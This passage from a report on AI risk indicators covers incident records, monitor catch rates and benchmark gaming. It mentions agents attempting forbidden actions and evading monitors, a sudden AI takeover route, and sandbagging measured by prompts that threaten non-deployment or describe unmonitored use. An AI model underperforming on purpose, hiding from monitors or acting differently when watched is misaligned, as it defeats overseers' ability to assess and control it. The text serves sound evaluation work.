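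The limits are calculated from the record alone, so someone who finds the causal reason convincing may fairly expect a detection rate above 47%, but a sceptic has no such reason to. Waiting for more incidents may not settle the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. With one independent incident a year, a test that saturated after two years would cover only two incidents, and its lower limit could be at most 22%.

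### Learning from smaller events

An evaluator can build a longer record from minor incidents, such as an agent opening a file without permission. An indicator that signalled before 150 of 200 independent incidents of this kind would have a detection rate of 75%, with a standard error of only about 3 percentage points.

How well an indicator that predicts minor incidents would warn of a disaster depends partly on how disasters develop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, in which case minor incidents may be early stages of the same process. Barrett and colleagues also describe a sudden route, drawn from the literature, in which an AI system takes over openly and rapidly. An indicator that predicts careless file access might give no warning of such a takeover.

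Minor incidents are usually ones that people managed to contain. The feared event may be one in which containment fails, and we can learn little about such failures from a record of contained incidents. Similarly, Correia and colleagues' banking models identified weak banks well but underestimated the wave of failures in 1930–33.

The record also includes only the incidents that people notice. Suppose agents attempt 100 forbidden actions a quarter and monitors catch 80. If newer agents make as many attempts but monitors catch only 20, recorded incidents fall by three-quarters even though the danger has probably grown. An indicator that correctly kept signalling danger would then appear to be raising more false alarms.

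Smaller events are most useful when they share a causal step with the feared one. If the worry is that supervisors react too slowly, hundreds of harmless cases in which an agent finished before anyone looked would test that step directly. The evaluator should also report results by severity. If the indicator caught 80% of trivial incidents, 70% of moderate ones and 40% of the worst, the average would be a poor guide to how it would perform on anything more serious. A steady rate across all three groups would be more encouraging, though applying it to a catastrophe would still be extrapolation.

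Simulations like those of Huang and colleagues can include outcomes too dangerous to allow in practice, so they can come closer in kind to the feared event than minor incidents do. But the simulated agents act in an artificial setting, whereas minor incidents happen in real ones. Good results from both would therefore be more convincing than good results from either alone.

### When developers or models can change the reading

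Once developers know an indicator, they may be able to change its reading without changing the danger it is meant to track. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases that raised doubts about benchmark scores. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. In the other case, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. High scores were good publicity in both cases, but a developer has a reason to want a low score if crossing a warning threshold would delay its product.

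Training a model to do better on an indicator can be legitimate, because it may also reduce the harm the indicator is meant to predict. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to weaken the motives on which it had scored above 0.3, its failure rate in their simulations fell from 32% to 25%. But more than three-quarters of the failures remained. If similar training pushed a model's motive score almost to zero, the risk score would make it look as if the danger had nearly disappeared.

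A model's score can also depend on what its prompt reveals about the test. Huang and colleagues measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by asking the same questions under different prompts. In one comparison, one prompt included a warning that scoring above a threshold would prevent the model's deployment, and the other set no limit. Another comparison used questions about hazardous knowledge, with prompts that described either a monitored evaluation or unmonitored use. On a scale from 0 to 1, sandbagging averaged 0.18 and situational awareness, which includes recognising that a monitor is present, averaged 0.71.

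Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly under a neutral prompt and 55% when the prompt mentions the indicator's threshold. An indicator with a 60% threshold would signal only under the neutral prompt. Evaluators can look for such gaps, but they would find none if the model treated both prompts as tests and underperformed equally on both.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend test sets with strict access controls and a regular supply of new questions. But new questions can make scores hard to compare over time, and outsiders can't check an indicator that is entirely secret. One compromise is to publish the event, warning window and scoring rule, but keep the questions private until the test is retired, when an independent body would release them.

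The evaluator can also compare test results with data that developers find harder to adjust, such as independently audited logs of blocked actions in everyday use. If agents try to get around restrictions less often in tests but more often in those logs, the evaluator should doubt the tests before concluding that the danger has fallen.
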